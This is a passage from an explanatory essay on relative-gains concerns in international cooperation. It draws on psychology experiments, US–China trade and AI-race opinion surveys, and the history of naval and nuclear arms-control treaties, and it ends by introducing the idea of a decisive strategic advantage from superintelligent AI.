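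A player earns 1 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does, and both do best when both cooperate. Yet at least one player defected in 72 percent of plays. If the two players chose independently and were equally likely to defect, each defected almost half the time.

A defector in this game gives up 1 point and reduces the other player's payoff by 3. A player whose r, the weight on the other's payoff, is above 1/3 would accept that trade. A player who only fears falling behind would cooperate with a cooperator, but might defect against a likely defector to avoid getting 1 while the other gets 3. In a small model Shutters builds on this fear, nobody values being ahead, but cooperation still collapses once more than half of the population defects if players mind each point of the other's lead as much as losing a point of their own.

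Some of the players may have misread the table or lost interest. Early experimenters rarely checked whether participants understood the payoffs, as Shutters acknowledges. The essay also suggests that a similar motive helped wreck the 1994 nuclear agreement between the United States and North Korea. A game played for tokens is weak evidence for this, because a government that thinks it needs a bomb to survive has reason to keep one even if it doesn't care what the United States gains.

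### How many people are competitors?

Psychologists call the weight that a person gives to someone else's payoff their social value orientation. A common test, the Triple Dominance Measure, asks people nine times to choose between three ways of dividing points with a stranger. One question looks like this:

| Type of choice | Points for oneself | Points for the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 480 | 480 |
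| Individualistic | 540 | 280 |
| Competitive | 480 | 80 |

The competitive option gives the chooser 60 fewer points than the individualistic one, and the other person 200 fewer. Under the formula V − rW, only someone with an r above 0.3 would choose the competitive option. By the same reasoning, someone who chooses the equal split has an r below −0.3, which means they value the other person's gain, unless they just like equality.

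*Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?* compares this test with a newer one, the Slider Measure, using answers from 8,021 people, most of them students, in 31 countries and regions.

| Orientation | Triple Dominance Measure | Slider Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Individualistic | 32.4% | 41.6% |
| Competitive | 13.7% | 2.7% |

The percentages for the Triple Dominance Measure leave out the 17 percent of participants who didn't choose the same type of option at least six times. If we include them, the share of competitors falls to 11 percent.

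The Slider Measure finds so few competitors largely because of its design. In four of its six main questions, the choice that earns a person the most points also gives them the biggest lead, so competitors and individualists answer alike. The 2.7 percent figure is probably too low. But the Triple Dominance Measure offers a competitive option in every question, which may encourage competitive answers. Perhaps one person in ten is a competitor by this standard, and more than half lean toward cooperation.

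Competitors matter out of proportion to their numbers because tit for tat, the usual way to sustain cooperation, usually doesn't work on them. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?* reviews past experiments in which prosocial and individualistic players both cooperated with a partner who used tit for tat, but competitors tended not to. This fits the earlier calculation that the discount factor needed for cooperation rises towards 1 as r does.

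The tests predict behaviour only modestly. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009), which pooled 82 studies, found a correlation of 0.30 between people's orientation and how much they cooperated. The correlation was 0.39 when participants played for nothing and 0.23 when they played for money. At 0.23, orientation accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in behaviour.

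### Fairness as a rival explanation

Someone who turns down a smaller share may want to keep the other side from getting ahead, or may think the split unfair. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), wrote the second motive as a formula. For two people it is

U = V − α × (the other's lead) − β × (one's own lead),

where a lead counts as zero if there isn't one. The number α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is zero or more and no larger than α. Grieco's formula has the same form, with α equal to k and β equal to −k, because his states gain from a lead.

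The relative-gains and fairness theories both predict that people dislike being behind, so we can't tell which is right when someone refuses the smaller share. Their predictions differ for people who are ahead, because someone who seeks relative gains likes a bigger lead, while someone who cares about fairness is bothered by it.

### Trade deals in surveys

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups of respondents different versions of a question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is the cause.

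In *Motivations for Choice* (2002), David Rousseau asked students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to Russia, China, Japan or Canada. Respondents were more willing to accept the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Fear of attack doesn't explain this well, because Japan was an ally and Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons. Respondents may have been thinking about which countries' firms competed with American ones. Since only the partner's name changed, the answers could also reflect which countries people liked.

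Rousseau also tested people's behavior as well as their stated views, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But defection in that game is hard to interpret, because players may defect to beat the other player or only to raise their own score. The game that Scodel and Minas used gives clearer evidence, because defecting in it always lowers a player's own score.

In *How Americans Think About Trade* (2001), Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro wrote twelve scenarios that varied how the United States did compared with its partner, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Support for trade restrictions was highest when the United States lost ground to a rich enemy. A sizable share of respondents reasoned like "intuitive neorealists", which fits Grieco's expectation that k, the sensitivity to relative gains, is higher towards an adversary. The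 effect of the partner's wealth is more ambiguous, because a rich country can do more with its gains, but many people would also think it fairer for a poor country to get the larger share.

Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim reached a different result in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017). They told a national sample of Americans about a policy that would create a fixed number of American jobs, and varied how many jobs the partner country would gain or lose. On average, this made no difference to support. People who thought one country's jobs came at another's expense, or who thought some groups should dominate others, were more opposed when the partner gained too. Yeung and Quek point out that two opposite reactions could cancel out in the average. When the partner loses jobs, respondents who want America to be ahead should like the policy more, while those who don't want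 to put foreigners out of work should like it less.

Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun, in *Fair Share?* (2021), found that Americans judge trade by fairness, but not impartially. They object to unequal gains more strongly when their own country gets the smaller share, which in Fehr and Schmidt's terms means that α (aversion to getting less than others) is larger than β (aversion to getting more).

### Gaining less than China, and hurting China more

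Yeung and Quek designed their experiment to separate the wish to be ahead from the wish not to do harm. In August 2018, a few months into the US-China trade war, they surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. About half read a proposal to remove limits on imports, which would benefit both Americans and foreigners. The rest read a proposal to impose limits, which would help Americans and hurt foreigners. The other country was either China or an unnamed "Country X".

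Some respondents in each group also read that the effect on the foreigners would be much larger than on Americans. Everyone then rated the policy from 0 to 6. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra sentence had no effect.

| Proposal | Partner | Change in support after the extra sentence | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits (both sides gain) | China | −0.71 | 0.0004 |
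| Remove limits (both sides gain) | Country X | −0.29 | 0.08 |
| Impose limits (Americans gain, foreigners lose) | China | −0.57 | 0.006 |
| Impose limits (Americans gain, foreigners lose) | Country X | −0.80 | 0.0001 |

The top row is direct evidence that ordinary people take a rival's gain into account. Americans would get the same benefit either way, but support fell by about an eighth of the scale when respondents learned that the Chinese would get more. For Country X the drop was smaller, and chance could explain it. Yeung and Quek conclude that the concern is stronger towards China. That is plausible, but the two drops differ by 0.42, and a rough calculation from the p-values puts the standard error of that difference at about 0.26, so chance could explain it too.

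The bottom two rows are harder for the realist account to explain. If Americans wanted only to be further ahead, they would have liked the import limits more when the limits did China greater harm. Instead, they liked the limits less, even during a trade war.

To see what kind of preference fits both results, suppose that each policy brings Americans 2, and that the partner gains 2 or 5 if the limits go, and loses 2 or 5 if they are imposed. The table gives the value of each policy to five imaginary respondents. (In the experiment, respondents who didn't see the extra sentence learned only that both sides would gain, and could guess at the shares.)

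| What the respondent cares about | Partner gains 2 | Partner gains 5 | Partner loses 2 | Partner loses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country's gain only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Relative gains (r = 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Falling behind only (k = 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| The partner's welfare as well (r = −0.25) | 2.5 | 3.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Inequality (α = 0.5, β = 0.25) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

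Support fell when the partner's gain grew, and it also fell when the partner's loss grew. A single respondent would react in both ways only if they disliked inequality in both directions, but a mixed population could produce the same averages if some people feared falling behind and others sympathised with foreigners.

The reasons respondents wrote suggest that sympathy is part of the answer. When the limits would hurt the Chinese more than they helped Americans, the share of respondents who cited other people's welfare rose by 16 percentage points, and the share who gave a selfish reason fell by the same amount. Most of those concerned with others wrote that they didn't want foreigners to suffer, and some mentioned equality. Respondents mentioned fear of Chinese retaliation no more often when the harm was larger, and cautious people didn't turn against the policy more than others did, which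 makes fear of retaliation a less likely explanation.

Nationalists, foreign-policy hawks and Republicans minded China's larger gain more than other respondents and felt less sympathy for the Chinese. The wording may have encouraged sympathy, because the questions described the welfare of Chinese citizens and didn't mention the Chinese state. A question about revenue for the Chinese navy might have prompted more of the concern that realists predict and less sympathy.

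### Respondents who expect their country to decline

Grieco predicted that a declining power would care more about its partners' gains. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022), in the conference draft *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, tested a closely related idea on 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese in the winter of 2020–21. Respondents read that their government was considering a trade agreement. Some then saw a graph forecasting either that their own economy would pull ahead of the partner's by 2030 or that the partner's would overtake theirs. Others saw a forecast that named the two countries and showed China overtaking the United States. The table shows average support on a scale from −2 to 2.

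| What respondents learned | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about future power | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| An unnamed partner will overtake their country | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| China will overtake the United States | 0.1 | about 0.6 |

The draft describes the American results as drops of 43 and 86 percent. Those figures exaggerate the change because they depend on where zero falls on the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answers would fall from 3.7 to 3.4 and 3.1, or by 8 and 16 percent. A fall of 0.6 on a scale four points long is still a substantial effect for one graph and a few sentences to have.

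News of decline lowered support in both countries, while news of a rise made no significant difference in either. This looks more like a fear of falling behind than a wish to get ahead. The pattern held among both Democrats and Republicans, though the effect was weaker among Democrats.

The Chinese answers in the bottom row don't fit so well. These respondents had just read that China would overtake the United States, so they had little reason to fear falling behind, yet they were the least keen of the Chinese groups. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that they reacted to the name of the United States at a time of tension. The same could be true of Americans who read about China, since no American group saw a forecast that China would stay behind.

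The experiment also did not tell respondents how much each side would gain from the agreement. People who expect their economy to decline may oppose a trade deal because they fear for their own jobs, regardless of the partner's share. Nguyen and colleagues asked further questions to identify the mechanism and found that people who read about decline expected their country to lose from the global order, but they could have expected absolute losses as easily as relative ones. *Great Power Dynamics and International Economic Cooperation* (2024), the published article, keeps the main conclusion that citizens of a rising power support bilateral cooperation more than citizens of a declining one.

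### The wish for a trade surplus

A country has a trade surplus if it exports more than it imports. One country's surplus with a partner is the partner's deficit, so a public that wants a surplus wants something its partner can't also have. Zhang and Zu (2025), in *Why Mercantilism?*, surveyed about 3,500 people in each of the United States and China in mid-2025. They classed people who favoured exports clearly more than imports as mercantilists. By this measure, 35 percent of Americans and 54 percent of Chinese were mercantilists. Another 38 percent of Americans and 29 percent of Chinese liked exports and imports about equally and more than average.

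In one experiment, Zhang and Zu told some respondents that a trade surplus brings wealth, jobs, security or national prestige. None of these arguments significantly changed the trade balance people wanted in either country. People's existing attitudes predicted their preferences better. Those who scored higher on nationalism or on questions about international influence were more likely to want a surplus in both countries. Among Americans, a liking for hierarchy between groups was not linked to wanting a surplus, although it had mattered in Mutz and Kim's experiment.

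A second experiment, which used a conjoint design, asked people to choose between packages of seven policies, including tariffs, import quotas, export subsidies and a cheaper currency. The contents of the packages varied at random so that researchers could estimate how much each policy mattered. Respondents in both countries tended to prefer policies that would raise the surplus, but Americans focused on reducing imports and Chinese respondents on increasing exports.

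This is only indirect evidence about relative gains. A country can run a deficit with its partner and still gain more from the trade, because cheap imports are a benefit. Many people who want a surplus probably think of exports as income and imports as spending. If so, they want an absolute gain but are mistaken about how to get it. Their government will still find it hard to sign balanced deals with governments whose voters think the same way.

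### Opinion on the AI race

Polls on AI are mostly about leadership. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important. Fifty-four percent of Republicans answered "extremely" or "very important", compared with 34 percent of Democrats. People over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to give one of these answers.

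In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents surveyed that spring rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. Pew's 2026 figure is lower, but it leaves out people who answered "somewhat important." Including them raises it to 77 percent, so the difference between the surveys doesn't show that interest faded.

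Neither number measures r. A person may want America to lead because leading firms earn more, which is an absolute gain, or because someone has to set the rules and they trust Washington to do it. RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China led, which helps a little. People who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that many Americans want leadership for the opportunities AI offers, and that worry about China comes from a broader view of the rivalry. The survey can't prove this, but the two answers would probably move together if both came from a single wish to be ahead.

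Americans may also feel they are already behind in AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 36 percent said China is more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States is, and 33 percent weren't sure. In the trade experiments, forecasts of being overtaken made people less willing to cooperate. Pew didn't ask about an agreement on AI, so it is unknown whether the same is true of one.

Survey respondents can say that leadership is important without considering what they would give up for it. Polls by the firm Change Research present voters with a trade-off between stricter AI rules and American competitiveness. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if these might let China take the lead. Republicans were less supportive than other voters,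 but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. An earlier poll of 2,299 voters, in March 2025, found that a majority wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

The 2025 poll also found majority support for slowing China's AI development. Slowing a rival brings voters no direct benefit, so this result is closer to the preference Grieco described than answers about leadership are. The answers suggest that voters care somewhat about China's progress but more about their own safety. However, the safety question described the risk mildly, as possibly losing the lead. Voters might answer differently if a poll described what China would do with a decisive advantage.

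An older experiment suggests that such framing can matter, though perhaps not by much. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave some Americans a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, others a warning about the dangers of an arms race, and others an appeal to common humanity. They then asked about military investment in AI and about working with China to avoid an arms race. Most of the messages changed little, but the warning reduced support for military investment. On average, respondents leaned towards both investment and cooperation. The survey took place in June 2018, years before chatbots were widely used, so it is better evidence of how people treat an unfamiliar rivalry than of current opinion.

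### From the public to its leaders

Fearon asked for evidence that leaders expected a partner's gain to bring danger. A survey of voters can't provide that evidence, but it can show how much public support leaders may lose by ignoring the gap in gains. A president who doesn't mind China's larger gain may still reject an unequal deal because voters do mind, and will then behave like someone with a positive r. Nguyen and colleagues note that even China's government, which doesn't face competitive national elections, consulted the public about its response to the trade war.

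Leaders also influence voters. Yeung and Quek's respondents had heard months of speeches about winning and losing at trade, and they might have held different opinions under a different president. When voters and leaders agree, a single poll can't show whether the voters persuaded the leaders or the leaders persuaded the voters.

Surveys that question both groups are rarer. In one, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) found that majorities of American and Chinese elites saw the other country as a competitor, as did most of the American public and a plurality of the Chinese public. Elites in both countries still gave priority to strengthening the relationship, especially economic cooperation. Most American elites expected more stability if the United States remained the leading power, while Chinese elites preferred a balance of power. The public can also want both leadership and trade. Smeltz and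 Dong, in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, report that both publics think trade benefits their country.

Leaders also have different information from survey respondents. A pollster can tell respondents as a fact that China will gain more, whereas a minister has to work from estimates that officials dispute, and may know of military uses that no pollster would mention. Because there are so few leaders, the average citizen's attitude may also be a poor guide to theirs. If one person in ten is a competitor, and two rival states chose their leaders at random, there would be a 19 percent chance that at least one leader was a competitor. States don't choose at random, and the struggle for high office may favour people who like to win or people who have learned to make deals.

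## Can an agreement keep either side from gaining on the other?

Even if a government or its voters fear a partner's gain, it can sign a deal whose terms keep the partner from pulling ahead. Fearon argued that relative gains block cooperation only when states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their bargaining power. Negotiators have six main ways to divide the gains.

| Device | How it works | What it addresses |
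|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling | Both sides accept the same limit | A future lead in whatever the limit covers |
| Fixed ratio | Each side's limit is a set proportion of the other's | Any change in the present ranking |
| Unequal cuts to an equal end point | The side with more gives up more | A lead that already exists |
| Side payment | The side that gains more gives something in return | A gap that the main terms leave open |
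| Phased exchange | Each side carries out its part in small steps | The lead a cheater could win along the way |
| Review or exit clause | Either side can reopen the terms or leave | A wrong forecast of who would gain |

Suppose A and B each promise to scrap 1,000 missiles. If A scraps all 1,000 first and B then cheats by scrapping none, B ends up 1,000 ahead. If they take turns scrapping 100, B can get only 100 ahead before A stops.

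An exit clause helps A if it has misjudged the deal's effects, but not immediately. Suppose B gains 20 missiles a year on A under the treaty. If A must give six months' notice and then needs two years to restart production, it falls another 50 missiles behind before it can begin to catch up. B can also use the clause to leave as soon as its lead becomes useful.

Equal limits are also easier to agree on. In *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon repeats Schelling's argument that a focal point, an outcome that stands out from the alternatives, can settle a dispute over shares. Equal limits are an obvious focal point, whether or not they make the two sides equally safe.

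### The naval ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of five powers. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000 (60 percent of the American total), and France and Italy 175,000 each (official text, treaty archive of Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO, 1924).

Many Japanese officers had wanted 70 percent of American strength. They reckoned that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be 50 percent larger than the defender's. A 70 percent ratio would make the American fleet only 43 percent larger than Japan's, while a 60 percent ratio would make it 67 percent larger. The American navy made much the same assessment, according to Nakatani in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, so the American delegation insisted on the lower figure.

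Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted a 60 percent ratio over his officers' protests. In return he got Article XIX, which banned further fortification of certain American, British and Japanese islands in the Pacific. Without strong bases near Japan, the larger American fleet would struggle to fight there. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, agreed to the ban because he thought Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. This made the concession a good side payment, since Washington gave up little and Tokyo gained a lot.

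The bargain held for over a decade. The treaty also capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers, but it set no limit on the number of cruisers or smaller warships. The navies kept competing in cruisers. When the powers met in London in 1930 to limit those too, Japanese dissenters began to attack the whole system. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed two years later. A fixed ratio is hard on a rising power because it locks in an inferiority that would otherwise be temporary.

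### SALT I and the Jackson Amendment

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty set equal limits on missile defences, and the Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers at unequal levels. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the land-based totals as 1,054 American launchers and 1,618 Soviet ones. Each side could add launchers on submarines, up to a ceiling, if it dismantled the same number of older launchers.

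The United States accepted the lower numbers partly because only the Soviet Union was building. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes defending the agreement, estimated that the Soviet Union could have more than 1,000 submarine missiles in five years at its current pace. The United States could not have its next class of submarine before 1978.

| Submarine missile launchers | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lead |
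|---|---|---|---|
| At signing, including those under construction | 656 | 740 | 84 |
| Most the agreement allowed | 710 | 950 | 240 |
| Forecast for 1977 without an agreement | 656 | over 1,000 | over 344 |

The agreement let the Soviet Union gain 156 launchers on the United States from the position at signing, but the forecast was that it would gain at least 104 more without the agreement. An analysis of the agreements published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) notes that their defenders chose the comparison with the forecast and deliberately ignored the change since signing. The forecast is the right baseline for deciding whether to sign, because the alternative is no deal. But it rests on a guess about what the rival would have built, and a government that wants a treaty has a reason to overestimate this.

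The Interim Agreement also left out long-range bombers and did not count warheads. The United States had about three times as many of these bombers as the Soviet Union and more than twice as many warheads. The agreement was to last five years, and either side could leave on six months' notice. According to the documents in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the American delegation warned that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides had not agreed on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years.

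Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted détente, thought the terms dangerous. In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 for his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The amendment did not define equality, and Jackson's own explanations varied, as Michael Krepon shows in *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). In early August Jackson wanted equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles. A week later he wanted equal numbers of launchers, with an allowance for throw-weight, the load a missile can carry. By September he was counting bombers too. Krepon thinks the amendment was meant to strengthen the American position in the next talks and to give Jackson a standard by which to condemn the result.

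### Equal ceilings in SALT II

SALT II met the demand for equal numbers. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), President Ford and General Secretary Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 that each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. The final treaty lowered this limit to 2,250 by the end of 1981, which would have required the Soviet Union to retire about 250. It also set equal limits on launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs).

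In the broadcast *The United States and SALT* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1979), one side of the debate praised the treaty for ending a Soviet numerical lead, and the other said it still failed Jackson's test. Both had a case. The treaty banned any increase in heavy land-based missiles, so the Soviet Union could keep its 308 launchers for them and the United States, which had none, could not build any. With ten warheads each, those 308 missiles could carry 3,080, while America's 550 Minuteman III missiles, with three each, carried 1,650.

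A limit on launchers favors whichever side can fit more warheads on each one. In the early 1970s that was the United States, which had fielded MIRVs first. Once the Soviet Union had developed MIRVs too, its larger missiles could carry more warheads, and it gained the advantage in land-based missiles.

Most of the delay between Vladivostok and the signing in June 1979 came from arguments over what to count. The two governments disagreed about whether the Soviet Backfire bomber had the range to count as a heavy bomber, and how to treat American cruise missiles. The Senate had not voted when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and President Carter then asked it to put the treaty aside. Both governments said they would respect the terms anyway, but President Reagan, who accused Moscow of violations, abandoned them in 1986.

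### Cutting unequal forces to the same level

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 avoided much of this argument by setting the limit at zero. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A limit of zero is equal for both sides whether one counts launchers, warheads or throw-weight. It is also easier to police, because a single missile is proof of a violation.

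Moscow gave up 1,000 more missiles than Washington under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but this doesn't show that it was indifferent to relative gains. The American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles given up in exchange could not reach the United States. The treaty also left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the Americans were strong. The United States withdrew in 2019 over what it called Russian violations.

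The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) limited NATO and the Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters each between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Warsaw Pact had far more tanks and artillery, so it had to cut more. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

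The Warsaw Pact dissolved the following year, and its former members later began joining NATO. The treaty still counted Poland's tanks with the eastern group after Poland became an American ally. A revised version with national ceilings never took effect. Russia stopped implementing the treaty in 2007 and left in 2023. Equal limits for the two blocs had addressed the danger of a massed Soviet attack, but they depended on countries not changing sides.

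### Reciprocity in trade

Trade negotiators have their own parity rule, reciprocity, under which each government tries to get tariff cuts worth as much as those it gives. A simple measure of a cut's worth is its size multiplied by the value of the imports it affects. If A cuts tariffs by 10 percentage points on 20 billion dollars of imports, and B cuts them by 5 points on 40 billion, each has conceded 2 billion dollars.

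Reciprocity balances what the two sides concede, but their gains may still differ. B's firms may be better placed to expand their exports, so equal concessions could easily produce the tariff deal in which A gains 2 billion and B gains 5 billion. Reciprocity helps settle the bargaining and lets ministers tell voters that they gave nothing away, but it does less to keep one economy from gaining on the other.

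Governments also argue about the formula for cutting tariffs. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators started from a 50 percent cut in each industrial tariff. The European Community, whose tariffs were fairly uniform, objected that America's highest tariffs would still keep goods out. Halving reduces a 40 percent tariff to 20 percent and a 10 percent tariff to 5. In the Tokyo Round, the Community and others used a formula that turned a tariff of *t* percent into 16*t* / (16 + *t*). It cuts 40 percent to 11.4 and 10 percent to 6.2, which brings unequal tariffs closer together than halving does.

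Trade has one advantage over arms control, which is that a neutral panel can settle disputes. When the European Community raised its duties on American poultry, trade rules allowed the United States to withdraw concessions of equal value. Washington put its loss at 46 million dollars a year, and the Europeans at 19 million. In 1963 an independent panel settled on 26 million, and the United States raised duties on that amount of European goods, including brandy and light trucks. No such panel judges nuclear forces. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe how the commissions overseeing the later American–Russian arms treaties could decide only by consensus. They conclude that any agreement on AI would need a way to adapt to rapid technical change.

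### Choosing the measure

When two sides have different mixes of weapons, whether their totals are equal depends on how much each weapon counts. Suppose A has 100 bombers and 200 missiles, and B has 50 bombers and 300 missiles. If a bomber counts as 1 point, which side is ahead, if either, depends on how many points a missile is worth.

| Points for each missile | A's total | B's total | Who is ahead? |
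|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 350 | B |
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 | neither |
| 0.25 | 150 | 125 | A |

If A is most afraid of missiles and B of bombers, A will use the first row and B the last. Each believes a freeze would lock in the other's lead, so both refuse it. But if each thinks its own speciality matters most, both believe they are ahead and will sign. Disagreement about how to measure strength can therefore help a deal as well as prevent one. Such a disagreement helped Washington and Tokyo in 1922, when they put different values on island bases.

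More often, each side proposes the measure that suits it. In 1985 Moscow offered to halve long-range nuclear systems. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* reports that, by Moscow's definition, this would have left 1,680 for the United States and 1,250 for the Soviet Union. The higher American total made the offer look generous, but Moscow's definition counted American weapons based near Europe that could reach Soviet soil and left out Soviet weapons that could reach only America's allies. The United States would have had to fit the forces protecting Europe and those protecting itself under a single limit.

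A dispute over how many troops each side has can outlast the negotiations to limit them. From 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed cutting their troops in central Europe to equal levels. In 1976 the Pact reported about 150,000 fewer ground troops than NATO estimated it had. If NATO was right, the Pact would have had to make much larger cuts than its own figures implied. The two sides never settled the difference, and the talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

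### New START and a third nuclear power

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, the treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed. The limit of 800 made it harder for either side to expand its deployed force quickly from reserves.

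The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and neither country has been under a legal limit since. Inspections had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. President Putin offered to observe them for another year if Washington did the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, President Trump declined and called for a new and better treaty.

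Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, explained the objections in a speech circulated as the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He said the limits had covered almost all of America's deployed nuclear forces but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile, because they left out shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has thousands. This compares America's deployed weapons with Russia's whole stockpile, and so omits the many warheads the United States has in storage, which DiNanno said it could use to expand its forces. Russia objects to that reserve. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reports that Moscow's ambassador in Geneva accused Washington of being ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles. Like A and B in the table, each government points to the category in which it is behind.

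DiNanno's other objection was that the treaty placed no limit on China. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A freeze would preserve a ratio of about eight to one. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, saying its arsenal is much smaller. An equal ceiling of 1,550 would be easier for Beijing to accept, but would not restrain China this decade if the Pentagon is right that China will have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

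With three states, equal limits would also leave each one outnumbered by the other two combined. If each had 1,550 warheads, it would face 3,100. Unequal limits would not solve this. For every state to have at least as many warheads as its two rivals combined, the total of all three arsenals would have to be at least twice itself, which is possible only if the total is zero. At their summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no talks on limits.

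### How equal do the two sides have to be?

Despite these difficulties, governments have signed and kept agreements that were only roughly balanced. Only two senators voted against the SALT I accords, although the Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union many more launchers than the United States. According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II*, supporters of SALT II held that the two forces were essentially equal and that small disparities between their components did not matter. Opponents thought American forces were becoming inferior, so even small disparities mattered.

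The supporters' argument is strongest for nuclear weapons that can survive an attack. According to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits*, the reasoning behind New START was similar, in that each side already had enough weapons to hold the other at risk. Suppose 600 of A's 1,550 warheads are on submarines that B cannot find. Those 600 survive whether B has 1,550 warheads or 2,000, so B gains very little from the extra 450.

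The record of signed treaties probably makes it look easier than it is to settle for a rough balance, because it leaves out the deals that failed because the balance wasn't close enough. How rough the balance can be depends on how much larger an attacking force must be than the defending force to win. If it must be 50 percent larger, as Japan's planners assumed, neither side can attack successfully as long as the weaker side has more than two thirds of the stronger side's forces.

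| How large an attacker must be, if the defender is 100 | Range of B's forces that keeps both safe, if A has 100 |
|---|---|
| 300 | 33 to 300 |
| 150 | 67 to 150 |
| 110 | 91 to 110 |
| 90 | none |

When defence is easy, negotiators can tolerate large errors in their count. In the third row the count has to be nearly exact, and a dispute over one bomber could matter. In the last row, the side that strikes first can win with the smaller force, so no ratio of forces protects both sides.

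MIRVs can create that last situation even between equals. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 land-based missiles with ten warheads apiece, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. A can destroy all 1,000 of B's missiles with 200 of its own and still have 800 left. Equal ceilings don't reduce this danger, but limiting the type of weapon can. If every missile carried one warhead, A would use up its whole force to destroy half of B's. In START II, signed in 1993, the United States and Russia agreed to ban land-based missiles with more than one warhead, but the treaty never took effect.

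## How does belief in a decisive AI advantage change the game?

When two sides are roughly equal, each can tolerate a small lead by the other as long as that lead is of little use. Some people expect advanced AI to change this, because the first state to build it might be able to overpower all the others. They usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Governments have to decide how to act before anyone knows what such a system could do, so their beliefs about it matter as much as the facts.

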